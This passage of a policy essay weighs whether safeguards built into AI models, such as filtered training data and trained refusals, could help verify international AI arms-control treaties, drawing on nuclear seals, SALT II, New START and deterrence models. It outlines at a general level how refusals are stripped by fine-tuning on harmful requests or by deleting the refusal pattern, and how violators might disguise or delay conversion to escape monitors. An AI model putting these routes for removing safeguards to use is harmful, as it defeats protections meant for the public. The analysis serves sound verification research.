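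Cochran estimates that a hidden centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. In Iran's case, according to Defense One, using only secret sites would at least have taken much longer than breaking out with everything the country had. A government that hides a conversion on a few chips is also slower, but the table suggests that it could accept the delay when the job is small.

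Spending on a few well-watched sites doesn't solve the problem either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a monitoring system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because a government that wants to cheat will look for that part and use it.

The best reply is that a longer conversion is more likely to be discovered. Suppose that leaks, inspections and intelligence give other governments a 5 per cent chance each month of finding out. They would have about a 2 per cent chance of catching a two-week conversion and a 40 per cent chance of catching one that lasts ten months. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of being caught was enough to make cheating unattractive. This argument holds only if the work keeps giving off signs for as long as it lasts, which quietly assembling a dataset may not. Even with a 32 per cent chance of detection,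 68 per cent of any attempted violations would still succeed.

Routine checks are a second reply, and in practice they matter more. Nuclear inspectors visit on a schedule linked to conversion time, without waiting for an alarm, so a violator has to finish between two visits or risk discovery. If conversion took 35 days, inspectors could examine the records of large data centres every month with some hope of finding a violation under way. They would have no such hope if it took two and a half hours. A barrier therefore gives warning only if it makes conversion last at least as long as the gap between inspections.

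### A cost that governments pay only once

The other serious objection is that a model, unlike denatured uranium, needs converting only once. For planning, the IAEA assumes that one nuclear weapon takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so five would take about 125 kilograms and five times the enrichment work. Other governments that learn of the programme after the first bomb can still interrupt production of the next four. If they learn of a model's conversion only after it is finished, there is no further conversion to interrupt.

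A government could also convert a model before it signs the agreement, or during a period of low tension, and store the file. It would then need no time for conversion, whatever safeguards developers put into later models. A treaty could require every member to declare and delete its converted models on joining, but inspectors cannot prove that no other copies exist.

Defenders of delay can answer that models soon become outdated. Finke assumes that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and both governments treat that gap as important. A government relying on a model it converted two years ago would have one that its rivals had long since surpassed. To keep up, it would have to keep converting new models, and each conversion would give monitors another chance to detect it. If each had a 40 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least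 one of three would be 78 per cent. If a conversion took ten months and the converted model stayed competitive for a year, the government would be at risk of discovery almost continuously.

The strength of this answer depends on what the model is for. In cyber operations or military planning, the opponent improves too, so an old model loses much of its value. Weapon design is different, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent will be just as helpful in five years. Later rounds of conversion may also be cheaper, since the government can reuse the dataset it collected for the first. In the specialised subjects where built-in barriers work best, a government that has converted one good model may never need to convert another.

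## The case that higher costs make conversion visible

The argument from detectability depends more on whether a conversion looks different from ordinary business than on how long it lasts. The theory behind it comes from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, from whom Hickey took the idea of distinguishability. In 2023 they pointed out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited some technologies and not others. They explain the difference by two properties, distinguishability and integration.

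### How outsiders tell the two uses apart

When outsiders can't easily tell military use from civilian use, a government can build weapons under cover of a peaceful project, and its rivals need better intelligence or closer inspections to catch it. Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable the two uses are. The right-hand column of the table extends their scheme to AI.

| Attribute | What an outsider compares | What a conversion barrier could change |
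|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Size, shape and other detectable signs | A small fine-tuning job could become one that draws noticeable power |
| Development pathway | How far the two uses share equipment and methods | Conversion could need its own dataset and specialists |
| Doctrine and deployment | Where and how the state uses the finished product | Very little, since a converted model can run on ordinary servers |
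| Speed of conversion | How fast a civilian asset can become a military one | Outsiders could have weeks or months in which to observe the work |

Warships are easy to identify by their physical attributes, such as size, shape and construction material, while some biological agents are microscopic. On the development pathway, it matters whether a civilian factory can make the weapon with the same machines or would have to pay to switch to a different process. Deployment distinguished Cold War missiles from space rockets, because armies put missiles in underground silos at isolated sites, while space agencies launched rockets from large pads above ground.

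A barrier affects the speed of conversion more directly than any other attribute. Slower conversion gives outsiders more time to notice it, but only if there is something to observe, which is why Vaynman and Volpe weigh speed together with the other attributes.

Integration, meaning how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy, determines how much an inspection reveals. A visit to a nuclear enrichment plant reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones may also learn how the country makes its other drones, and may bring home trade secrets about their power systems.

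### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Several changed category as they developed, so the dataset contains 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology. States reached agreements with little difficulty over monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States agreed on some limits in many of them, with few or no inspections. |
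| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some led to agreements, the nuclear one with close inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953 and space technology from 1970. One led to an agreement. |

Vaynman and Volpe use "dead zone" for cases where rivals need close inspections to tell a weapon from a civilian product, but such inspections would reveal too much about everything else. The only agreement they place there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems. Space technology fell into the dead zone as satellites and spacecraft took on many more jobs in the 1970s. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed.

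The pattern is suggestive, but five cases can't establish a rule. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves from qualitative case studies, with only two grades for each property. They also say that many other factors affect whether states cooperate. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors. AI models mostly belong in that group, so applying the scheme to AI goes beyond the cases that support it.

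Long-range rockets are the most useful case for conversion barriers, because space rockets and missiles became more distinct over time. In 1964 the US and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. American intelligence had already located the main sites of the Soviet space programme, but the programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The US therefore wanted inspectors at both kinds of facility, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971 space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known pads, while missiles had moved into silos. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the US stopped demanding inspections. The SALT agreements of the 1970s then limited long-range missiles.

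*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) had attributed the same change to satellite surveillance, which by the 1970s had improved enough to check compliance from a distance. The two explanations, which share an author, have different consequences for AI. If the talks of the 1970s succeeded because the rockets had diverged, making civilian and military models diverge could be worth a great deal; if they succeeded because satellites had improved, the money should go to sensors. The 1962 intelligence supports the divergence explanation, since the US could see the Soviet sites and still couldn't tell what they were for. But without satellites the US couldn't have counted the silos, so a barrier probably needs capable monitors to be of any use. Also, nobody designed the rockets to look different, whereas a developer would have to build an AI barrier on purpose.

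### Moving AI out of the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall firmly in the dead zone. They think military systems will look like civilian ones from outside, with any evidence of their purpose hidden in the code. They also think governments will refuse to let others inspect that code, because their armed forces and economies will both depend on the same technology. They suggest that states agree on rules for using such technologies instead of limits on possessing them, although other governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

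Hickey also rates foundation models as widely used and generally hard to distinguish, but finds that the difficulty varies through a model's development. Distinguishability is very low for algorithms, low for data, slightly higher for computing power and moderate for software, while military hardware is easy to recognise. The small dataset that a laboratory uses for fine-tuning reveals more about its purpose than the huge general collection it uses for pretraining. When a developer creates a barrier by filtering a subject out of pretraining, a violator therefore has to put that subject into a separate, more revealing dataset.

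A conversion barrier makes conversion easier to detect if it turns ordinary-looking fine-tuning into a project with its own computing, data and staff, at least one of which outsiders can observe. A barrier that only makes the work more expensive does not help detection. If undoing a safeguard takes a hundred times more computing but the job still looks like those that a large company runs every week, the violator stays hidden.

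Computing is easier to watch from a distance than data or staff, but it exposes small violators better than large ones, because a job that would be extraordinary for a university department is routine for a leading AI company. Data collection is a more specific sign of weapons work, since few businesses have any reason to assemble thousands of documents on warhead design, but it leaves little trace. Staff may be the most promising to monitor. If weapons scientists have to spend months working with machine-learning engineers, an intelligence service could follow their recruitment and travel.

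A sign's rarity among civilian projects matters more than its strength. Suppose that one AI project in 1,000 is a forbidden conversion, and that monitors watch for large fine-tuning jobs, which occur in 90 per cent of conversions and 5 per cent of ordinary projects. When monitors see such a job, the chance that the project is a conversion is less than 2 per cent. Now suppose that a barrier forces most violators into an activity that occurs in 90 per cent of conversions but in only one ordinary project in 10,000. The chance rises to 90 per cent. The monitors catch the same share of violators in both cases, but in the first, acting on what they saw would mean accusing dozens of innocent companies for every guilty one.

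A successful barrier would move a model from the bottom right-hand corner of the dataset's table to the top right, where technologies are widely used but outsiders can recognise the military versions. Warships and aircraft are in that category, and states have limited both. In eight of that category's 16 cases, states relied entirely on their own intelligence, and in seven others they accepted inspections restricted to certain places or times. Like data filtering, a barrier could work only for specialised weapons work. Hickey considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on models, because developers keep making models more general.

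### Aircraft that had to look different

Negotiators have sometimes written visible differences into a treaty. SALT II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Bombers caused a conversion problem because an air force can use the same airframe to drop bombs or refuel other aircraft. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, although the treaty listed the type as a heavy bomber. It did not want these tankers to count towards its limit, but the US did not want to ignore 31 potential bombers.

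The solution was a rule about "functionally related observable differences". An aircraft of a heavy bomber type would not count toward the limit if it had visible features indicating that it could not perform a bomber's mission, such as a tanker's lack of a working bomb bay. The other side had to be able to verify these features by national technical means, which are a country's own satellites and other intelligence systems. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

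Existing types of heavy bomber that did not carry long-range cruise missiles had to meet only a lower standard, "externally observable differences" from those that did. Such a difference could be a marker that had no effect on what the aircraft could do. A functional difference is more useful because a government that wants to cheat has to rebuild the aircraft rather than remove a marker.

The negotiators also fixed when a conversion would begin to count. A missile silo being converted to launch multiple-warhead missiles came under the tighter limit as soon as the work definitely showed its purpose. A submarine came under it when it first went to sea after conversion, and a bomber when it left the workshop. At each of these points, the other side had a good chance of observing the change. The main articles, which *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive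 Arms* reproduces, forbade deliberate concealment that would impede such observation. They also banned the conversion of other aircraft into heavy bombers.

The 1979 SALT II treaty put the burden on the owner of an ambiguous machine to make it look harmless. A rule that civilian AI models must contain conversion barriers would do the same, but it would meet only half of the treaty's standard, which called for differences in function that satellites could see. A model trained without any material on nerve agents differs in function from one trained on everything, but satellites cannot see the difference because both models are files of numbers on similar chips. An AI treaty would have to rely on signs of the conversion itself, which a government can delay or disguise more easily than it can hide a fleet of tankers.

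The US Senate did not ratify the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviets did not ratify it either, so it never had a full legal test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries still kept to its terms until 1986.

### The launch tubes that might be reopened

New START, which the US and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side to stop counting a launcher or bomber once it had made the weapon incapable of nuclear use. The conversion had to be done in a way the other side could confirm. The US used this rule for four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. Technicians removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. The US also converted 41 B-52H bombers, which mainly meant changing the equipment that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft.

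In February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry accepted that the published American totals met the treaty's limits but, according to TASS, complained that the US had excluded 56 launchers and 41 bombers after converting them in a way that Russia could not confirm. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, later told a Russian journal that Russia "cannot verify that this reequipment is irreversible", according to Interfax. He estimated that the US could put up to 2,000 warheads back on converted systems.

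The US replied that the treaty did not require an irreversible conversion, and that Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes remained disabled. The text gave the US some support, since the permitted procedures included removing critical components as well as shrinking the tube until no missile would fit. The two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same clause because it set no figure for how difficult a reversal should be. The difficulty was certainly modest for the bombers. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reported the US Air Force's own estimate, which is negligible in a military budget.

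The argument continued while relations between the two governments collapsed. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) rejected American allegations that Russia was violating the treaty, and Russia suspended its participation the same month. The ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives unsatisfactory implementation of parts of the treaty as one reason for the suspension. New START expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the right to look inside the bolted tubes.

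An AI agreement would face a worse version of the same dispute. American officials could at least argue that inspectors would notice an unbolted tube. Inspectors who confirm that an AI model's safeguard works today learn little about whether the model will stay restricted, because a government can copy the file and remove the safeguard somewhere else. The parties would have to agree in advance how much computing, data and time a reversal must take, and how to measure those amounts. Without an agreed figure, each government could accuse the other of relying on safeguards that are too easy to remove.

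Treaty drafters can avoid such disputes by counting the ambiguous item as a weapon. Under New START, according to the Congressional Research Service, a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead counted towards the nuclear limit. This was acceptable because the US planned to have only a few. Treating every convertible AI model as a weapon would bring most of the commercial industry under the treaty, and no government with such an industry would sign.

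### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman raise the most serious objection to any scheme that depends on monitoring. Monitoring has to be close enough to reassure the other side, but it also exposes information that would help that side in a war or an arms race. If it exposes too much, the monitored state will refuse. Some arms can't be limited at all, because the least monitoring that would reassure one government is more than the other can safely accept.

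Their mathematical model contains one government that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect unfinished work in that period. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheater would forfeit. G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left-hand side is the expected loss from exposure, either by the monitors or by the weapon's appearance. The right-hand side is the expected gain from trying.

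Slower work means a smaller λ and, as in Gan's model, less need for monitoring. In an invented example with S at 2, G at 6, k at 0.1 and periods of one month, monitors need a 60 per cent chance of detection each month if a weapon takes four months on average. They need about 17 per cent if the work takes ten months, and about 5 per cent if it takes twenty. Reaching 60 per cent might require resident inspectors with access to everything, while satellites and ordinary espionage might achieve 5 per cent. A barrier that slows conversion could therefore make an agreement workable when it would otherwise require too much access. Coe and Vaynman conclude more generally that faster and more reliable arming calls for closer monitoring, though they do not discuss AI or conversion barriers.

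Their supporting historical evidence comes from the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit aircraft. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from commercial to military production, so checking them would have required inspectors. Allied inspectors had done this work successfully in defeated Germany after 1919, but Britain would not accept inspectors at home because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. The same governments reached opposite results in the same years, and the speed and visibility of production account for much of the difference.

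Barriers could also let monitors inspect less revealing activities. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a government could do it at any military base, so inspectors would need access to all of them. At present, AI conversion resembles the weapons work. A strong barrier would add a large, slow step that monitors could check without reading anyone's files.

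The negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a similar solution. The US first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

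Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that governments between the wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been much easier to spot, but the loss to the economy would have been enormous. Their model does not cover such bargains, and they call for more research on them. A conversion barrier is a milder version of such a ban. The civilian product stays on the market but loses some ability, such as detailed chemistry, so that its military use is easier to recognise. The civilian loss has to be small for the bargain to be attractive.

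However, a barrier does not make civilian and military work any less integrated. If it pushes conversion into large data centres, monitors must watch the places where a country trains its best commercial models and may also process its intelligence. Measuring a building's electricity use exposes few secrets. But if the measurement raises a suspicion, inspectors have to go inside to resolve it, which could expose those secrets when the two governments already distrust each other.

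Before other governments rely on this barrier, they will also want proof that the developer really filtered the training data, but the data and the weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. Monitors who no longer had to examine every fine-tuning job might have to examine the original training run instead.

Open-weight models largely avoid this problem. Any government can download one, try to restore the missing ability and measure the cost, without requesting an inspection. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model, because they can query it but can't freely retrain it. Only its owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, then knows how much restoring the ability would cost.

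## The case that higher costs make a violation look deliberate

A barrier has to take real effort to remove if it is to delay or expose a violation, but not if it is only to show that the violation was deliberate. Even a barrier that an engineer could remove in an afternoon might be useful to a treaty, provided that nobody would remove it by accident. A government caught with a converted model would then have no innocent explanation, and its accusers could defend sanctions more easily at home.

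In the inequality B > pC + K, proof of intent raises the penalty C. Suppose other governments would impose a penalty of 600 for a deliberate violation and none for an accident. If they think the two equally likely, a violator should expect a penalty of 300 when caught. With the other figures from the first invented example (a gain of 100, a one-in-five chance of being caught and a conversion cost of 1), cheating is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the other governments are more than about 83 per cent sure that the violation was deliberate, even though the conversion cost is still 1.

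How sure they become after finding a broken barrier depends on a ratio:

odds of intent after the discovery = odds of intent before it × D/A

Here D is the share of deliberate conversions that break the barrier, and A is the share of innocent projects that break it. The cost of breaking it doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose every deliberate conversion breaks the barrier. Governments that start with even odds will then be more than 83 per cent confident that a violation was deliberate, as long as fewer than about one innocent project in five also breaks the barrier. Governments that trust the accused, and initially think a deliberate violation only 10 per cent likely, need a barrier that fewer than about one innocent project in 42 would break.

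### Seals that anyone can cut

Nuclear inspectors have relied on barriers of this kind for decades. An inspector seals a container by threading a wire through its fastening and a metal button less than an inch across, tying a knot and snapping a cap over it. Anyone with wire cutters can remove the seal in seconds. The IAEA states in its handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) that it did not design its seals to give any physical protection. Hymel (2014) makes the same point ("Seals are not locks!") in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia.

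The difficult part is replacing a seal without anyone noticing. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (Weichselbraun, 2019) draws on fieldwork at the IAEA to describe how the agency checks its seals. Technicians drop molten solder inside each cap, scratch it by hand and photograph the scratches. When an inspector brings the seal back, up to three years later, technicians cut it open and compare it with the photograph. A seal costs up to $40, about $3 of it for the metal and the rest for handling and record-keeping. IAEA experts have since designed a seal with patterns etched into its parts, so that nobody can copy or replace it undetected.

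A specialist told Nuclear Engineering International that checking the metal seals for tampering is "relatively subjective". The agency's technicians are reassured that they have never found a metal seal that someone opened and closed again without a trace, but other experts told Weichselbraun's readers long ago, in the literature on seals, that such a seal would go undetected.

A safeguard in an AI model could serve the same purpose, since it can be useful as evidence even if it is easy to undo. Developers could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. But the fingerprint would also change after harmless fine-tuning, and checking it would not show whether somebody had converted a copy elsewhere.

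Seals sometimes break innocently, when a crew hits one with equipment or has to open a container in an emergency. States are then supposed to tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. An inspector can look at the camera footage and question the operators. If doubt remains and the container held a significant amount of material, the inspector measures it again to settle whether any is missing. An inspector under an AI agreement has no such last resort, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

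### What Iran's broken seals proved

Iran removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006, and Weichselbraun compares the reactions. In mid-2004 it removed them from centrifuges it was still developing. The agency reported that its monitoring there could no longer be considered effective, but there was little public outcry. In August 2005 workers cut the seals at a uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. The agency could still monitor that plant, yet its board called an emergency meeting within days and in September found Iran in non-compliance. Iran removed more seals at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and the board referred the case to the UN Security Council the next month.

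So the reaction was mildest on the one occasion when removing the seals hampered the inspectors. Weichselbraun attributes the difference to Iran's November 2004 Paris agreement with Britain, France and Germany. Iran had promised to suspend the work while they negotiated, and had accepted the seals as a sign of it. After that, cutting a seal meant breaking a promise to three governments. Removing a conversion barrier would probably draw a stronger reaction for the same reason if the treaty named the barrier and each government promised to keep it in place, whereas a safeguard that a company adds on its own initiative involves no promise between states.

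Nobody disputed who had cut the seals in 2005, because Iran had announced its plans in a letter to the agency, but governments disagreed about the reason. Iran wrote that its negotiating partners had broken their promises and that it had a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The finding of non-compliance rested on conduct that the agency had reported two years earlier. Even in February 2006, the board recorded only "a lack of confidence in Iran's intentions", in a resolution that Weichselbraun quotes. A broken barrier can show that somebody acted on purpose, but other governments have to infer the motive from what else they know about the country.

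### Violations without a proven purpose

Treaty drafters can reduce what accusers have to prove. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons first describes its purpose as verifying that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Paragraph 28 is broader. As Cochran quotes it, inspectors should detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deter diversion through the risk of early detection. According to the blog post *For purposes unknown* (2025), the phrase came from Myron Kratzer, a leading drafter of the agreement. Under this wording, inspectors need to show only that material is missing, not where it went or why.

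Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, calls the phrase essential because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon and would probably see only hints of the work. A companion rule in paragraph 19 allows the agency's board to report a country if the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. But Carlson says the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the board can't conclude that diversion took place merely because it doesn't know the purpose. It has to investigate any reasonable explanation and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

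When a country has failed to declare something, Carlson starts by presuming that the failure may be part of a plan to divert material, and the country has to show otherwise. Some countries have done so. The board considered undeclared nuclear work in South Korea in 2004, and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008, to be very serious, but it did not find either country non-compliant. In both cases, poor training and weak regulators made an innocent explanation believable. A hidden enrichment plant would be too serious to explain this way.

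An AI treaty could copy the rule by making the unexplained removal of a required barrier a violation, whatever the model was for. This would change the outcome in the invented example, where a penalty scaled to governments' confidence doesn't deter the violator if they are only 51 per cent sure. If a finding on the balance of probabilities instead brings the full penalty of 600, cheating is no longer worthwhile.

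The nuclear rule depends on bookkeeping, however. Inspectors compare the records of a site with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

When inspectors count sealed items against the records, the difference should be zero. Converting an AI model removes nothing from the stock, so the records would still match, and inspectors would have to find the converted copy itself. In June 2025 a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards posted that Iran had moved all its enriched uranium before the Israeli strikes. *For purposes unknown* proposed sending inspectors to the Fordow site to see whether the cylinders were still there. That test would not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

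### Making the removal itself the offence

US copyright law treats breaking a technical lock as a wrong in its own right. Section 1201, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a protected work, including by removing or deactivating it. According to *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, an article by the law firm Stoel Rives, a congressional report compared the offence to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. The law also bans trade in tools designed mainly for circumvention. A treaty could likewise forbid removing a conversion barrier or publishing software or datasets made mainly for that purpose.

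The analogy is weak for conversions that a government carries out or orders, which are the ones a treaty most needs to cover. Section 1201 exempts authorised intelligence, investigative and security work by US federal, state and local government, whereas an AI treaty would have to bind those agencies. The ban also applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority. A developer that converted its own model on its government's orders would have that authority, so the treaty would need to drop this condition.

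### Accidental and deliberate removal

This argument assumes that ordinary civilian work leaves the barrier intact, which is often untrue of trained refusals. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and distinguished malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

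The figure for harmless fine-tuning is probably higher than a typical company would see, because the researchers tried many training settings and reported the most damaging one that left the model's general ability largely intact. They also tested harmless fine-tuning only on fairly small models. Still, a treaty that treated every case of weakened refusals as evidence of guilt would accuse many innocent developers.

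If inspectors treated only the highest scores as deliberate, a careful violator could aim for the middle of the gap between 0.35 and 0.85. Hossain and colleagues also ran a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. Three models scored between 0.39 and 0.56 after it, before the researchers tuned the defences. A government with a model in that range could blame a badly cleaned dataset. Some models also score high without tampering, and one from the French company Mistral started at 0.64. Inspectors would therefore need a recorded starting score for every model, much as the IAEA needs its photographs of scratched solder.

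Filtering a subject out of the training data should do better here, because a company that adapts a model for customer service will not teach it to design nerve agents by mistake. But deliberately undoing the filtering looks more like ordinary civilian work than removing refusals does. To remove refusals, somebody has to train the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or find and delete the pattern in its internal representations that produces refusals. Both are distinct acts with few civilian uses. To restore a filtered subject, somebody trains the model on technical documents, which is also how a drug company or an engineering firm adapts a model to its own field.

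| | Trained refusals | Subject filtered out of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Could civilian fine-tuning undo it by accident? | Yes, at least partly | Unlikely for specialised weapons knowledge |
| What does deliberate removal involve? | Training on forbidden requests with helpful answers, or deleting the refusal directly | Ordinary training on specialist documents |
| Where is the best evidence of intent? | In the training examples or the edit | In the collection of documents |
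| What would an accused government say? | A contractor fine-tuned the model carelessly | The work was defensive research |

A developer could use both barriers in one model. Suppose that careless fine-tuning defeats the refusals in one innocent project in five, and that an innocent project restores the filtered subject in one case in a hundred. If these accidents are unrelated, only one innocent project in 500 would do both, so finding both would easily convince even the trusting governments in the earlier example that the violation was deliberate. The accidents may well be related, though. A chemical defence institute has equally good reasons to teach its model about nerve agents and to want its questions answered, so it could break both barriers without planning to build a weapon. The treaty would have to require such institutes to declare their models in advance.

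### Proving the removal to others

A barrier that nobody breaks by accident is still useful only if the accusers can show who broke it. An IAEA seal hangs on a known container in a known building, and the government that controls the building has to account for the seal. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so a stripped copy shows that somebody acted on purpose but not who. The accusers would have to trace the copy to its source, and a hostile intelligence service could plant one to embarrass a rival.

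Closed models on military networks are a different problem because removing a refusal takes little computing and need not leave any sign outside the building. Other governments would learn of it only if the model leaked or an insider talked, and they might then have to choose between keeping quiet and revealing how they found out. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that a government can share information from treaty monitoring with allies and adversaries more easily than information from its own spies. In 2014, the US drew on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory, to respond to Russian activities in Ukraine. An AI treaty would need a similar source of shareable evidence, such as a right for inspectors to question a suspect model on site.

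An accused government may also have a lawful explanation. Armed forces have good reasons to remove refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal school. Military researchers already study how often models refuse legitimate military requests. If a government has openly removed refusals from some of its models, finding another model without them is weak evidence of a violation.

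Nuclear safeguards have a procedure for a similar difficulty. A country may take nuclear material out of inspection for a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion. It must tell the IAEA, promise not to make weapons with the material during that time, and agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the exemption will last. Members of an AI treaty could declare the models from which they had removed refusals, and would then have to explain any such model they had not declared.

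A declared model without refusals would also be a convenient starting point for forbidden work. The treaty would therefore need to limit the removal of refusals to subjects it doesn't cover, so that a model would discuss mortars but still refuse to discuss nerve agents. If harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general, developers probably couldn't remove them so precisely.

### Proof without a response

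Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a penalty either. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences. It allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help to guide a defence. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a very large one near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The rule should have left little room for excuses, since a government doesn't put a radar that size in the wrong place by accident, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

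According to Egel and Vaynman, many people argued at the time that the US should withdraw from the agreements the Soviet Union had violated before committing to any new one. The US stayed in the treaty, and the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while the violation was outstanding. They settled it only in 1989. Egel and Vaynman find this encouraging because it shows that arms control can survive cheating. It is less encouraging as a test of deterrence, because the evidence was about as plain as a treaty could make it, and the Soviet Union still kept its radar for years with only modest consequences.

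Doubt about Soviet motives was probably not the main thing holding the US back. Egel and Vaynman explain that the usual punishment for a violation is to violate the treaty in return or leave it, which destroys the agreement for everyone. Proof of intent doesn't make either option more attractive. It helps most where governments have a smaller penalty available and hesitate only because they are unsure the violation was deliberate. The Security Council could impose sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme without any country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 2015 deal let the other parties restore sanctions if Iran did not satisfy their complaints. An AI treaty could punish an undeclared removal with a fixed penalty of similar size, such as a compulsory inspection or a pause in chip exports. Governments would be more likely to carry out that penalty than to withdraw.

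## The case that higher costs buy little against governments

Delay, detection and proof of intent all assume that a government has to break a barrier to get the ability it wants. Sceptics think it rarely will. A government with several routes to a military model will take the cheapest, so the conversion cost K in the inequality B > pC + K is really the smallest of four figures:

K = min(undo the barrier, train a new model, adapt an unprotected model, order an unrestricted one)

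In the first invented example, K on its own had to reach 40 to stop a violation. Suppose developers build a barrier that costs 40 to undo, but an unprotected model can do the same job for 2. K is then 2, and the violation is still worthwhile.

Undoing a safeguard may be cheap for a state. Developers designed most existing safeguards with individuals and small groups in mind, and a cost that would stop a student would be a tiny part of a defence budget. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). A safeguard that cost $1 million to undo would cost half of one per cent of that maximum, and today's safeguards cost far less to undo.

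### Training a new model

A government that trains its own model decides what goes into it, so the barriers other developers build into their models don't constrain it. Training a leading model is expensive, but latecomers may pay less than the first developers did. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. They think DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on the output of Western models, against the rules of the companies that made them.

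A government that copied a filtered model this way would probably also copy its gaps, because a model that never learned a subject can't teach it. The government would have to add the subject from its own documents, which a country with a weapons programme already has. Compute thresholds also cover large training runs, so this route could at least be monitored under an agreement.

### Picking a model without the barrier

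Adapting an unprotected open-weight model takes much less computing. In March 2026 EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds models for armed forces, published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often 31 public models and three military ones refused military questions. The researchers' most trusted test had 221 questions, which US Army veterans wrote to resemble common requests that a model might treat as unsafe. The highest refusal rate on this test was 98.2 per cent.

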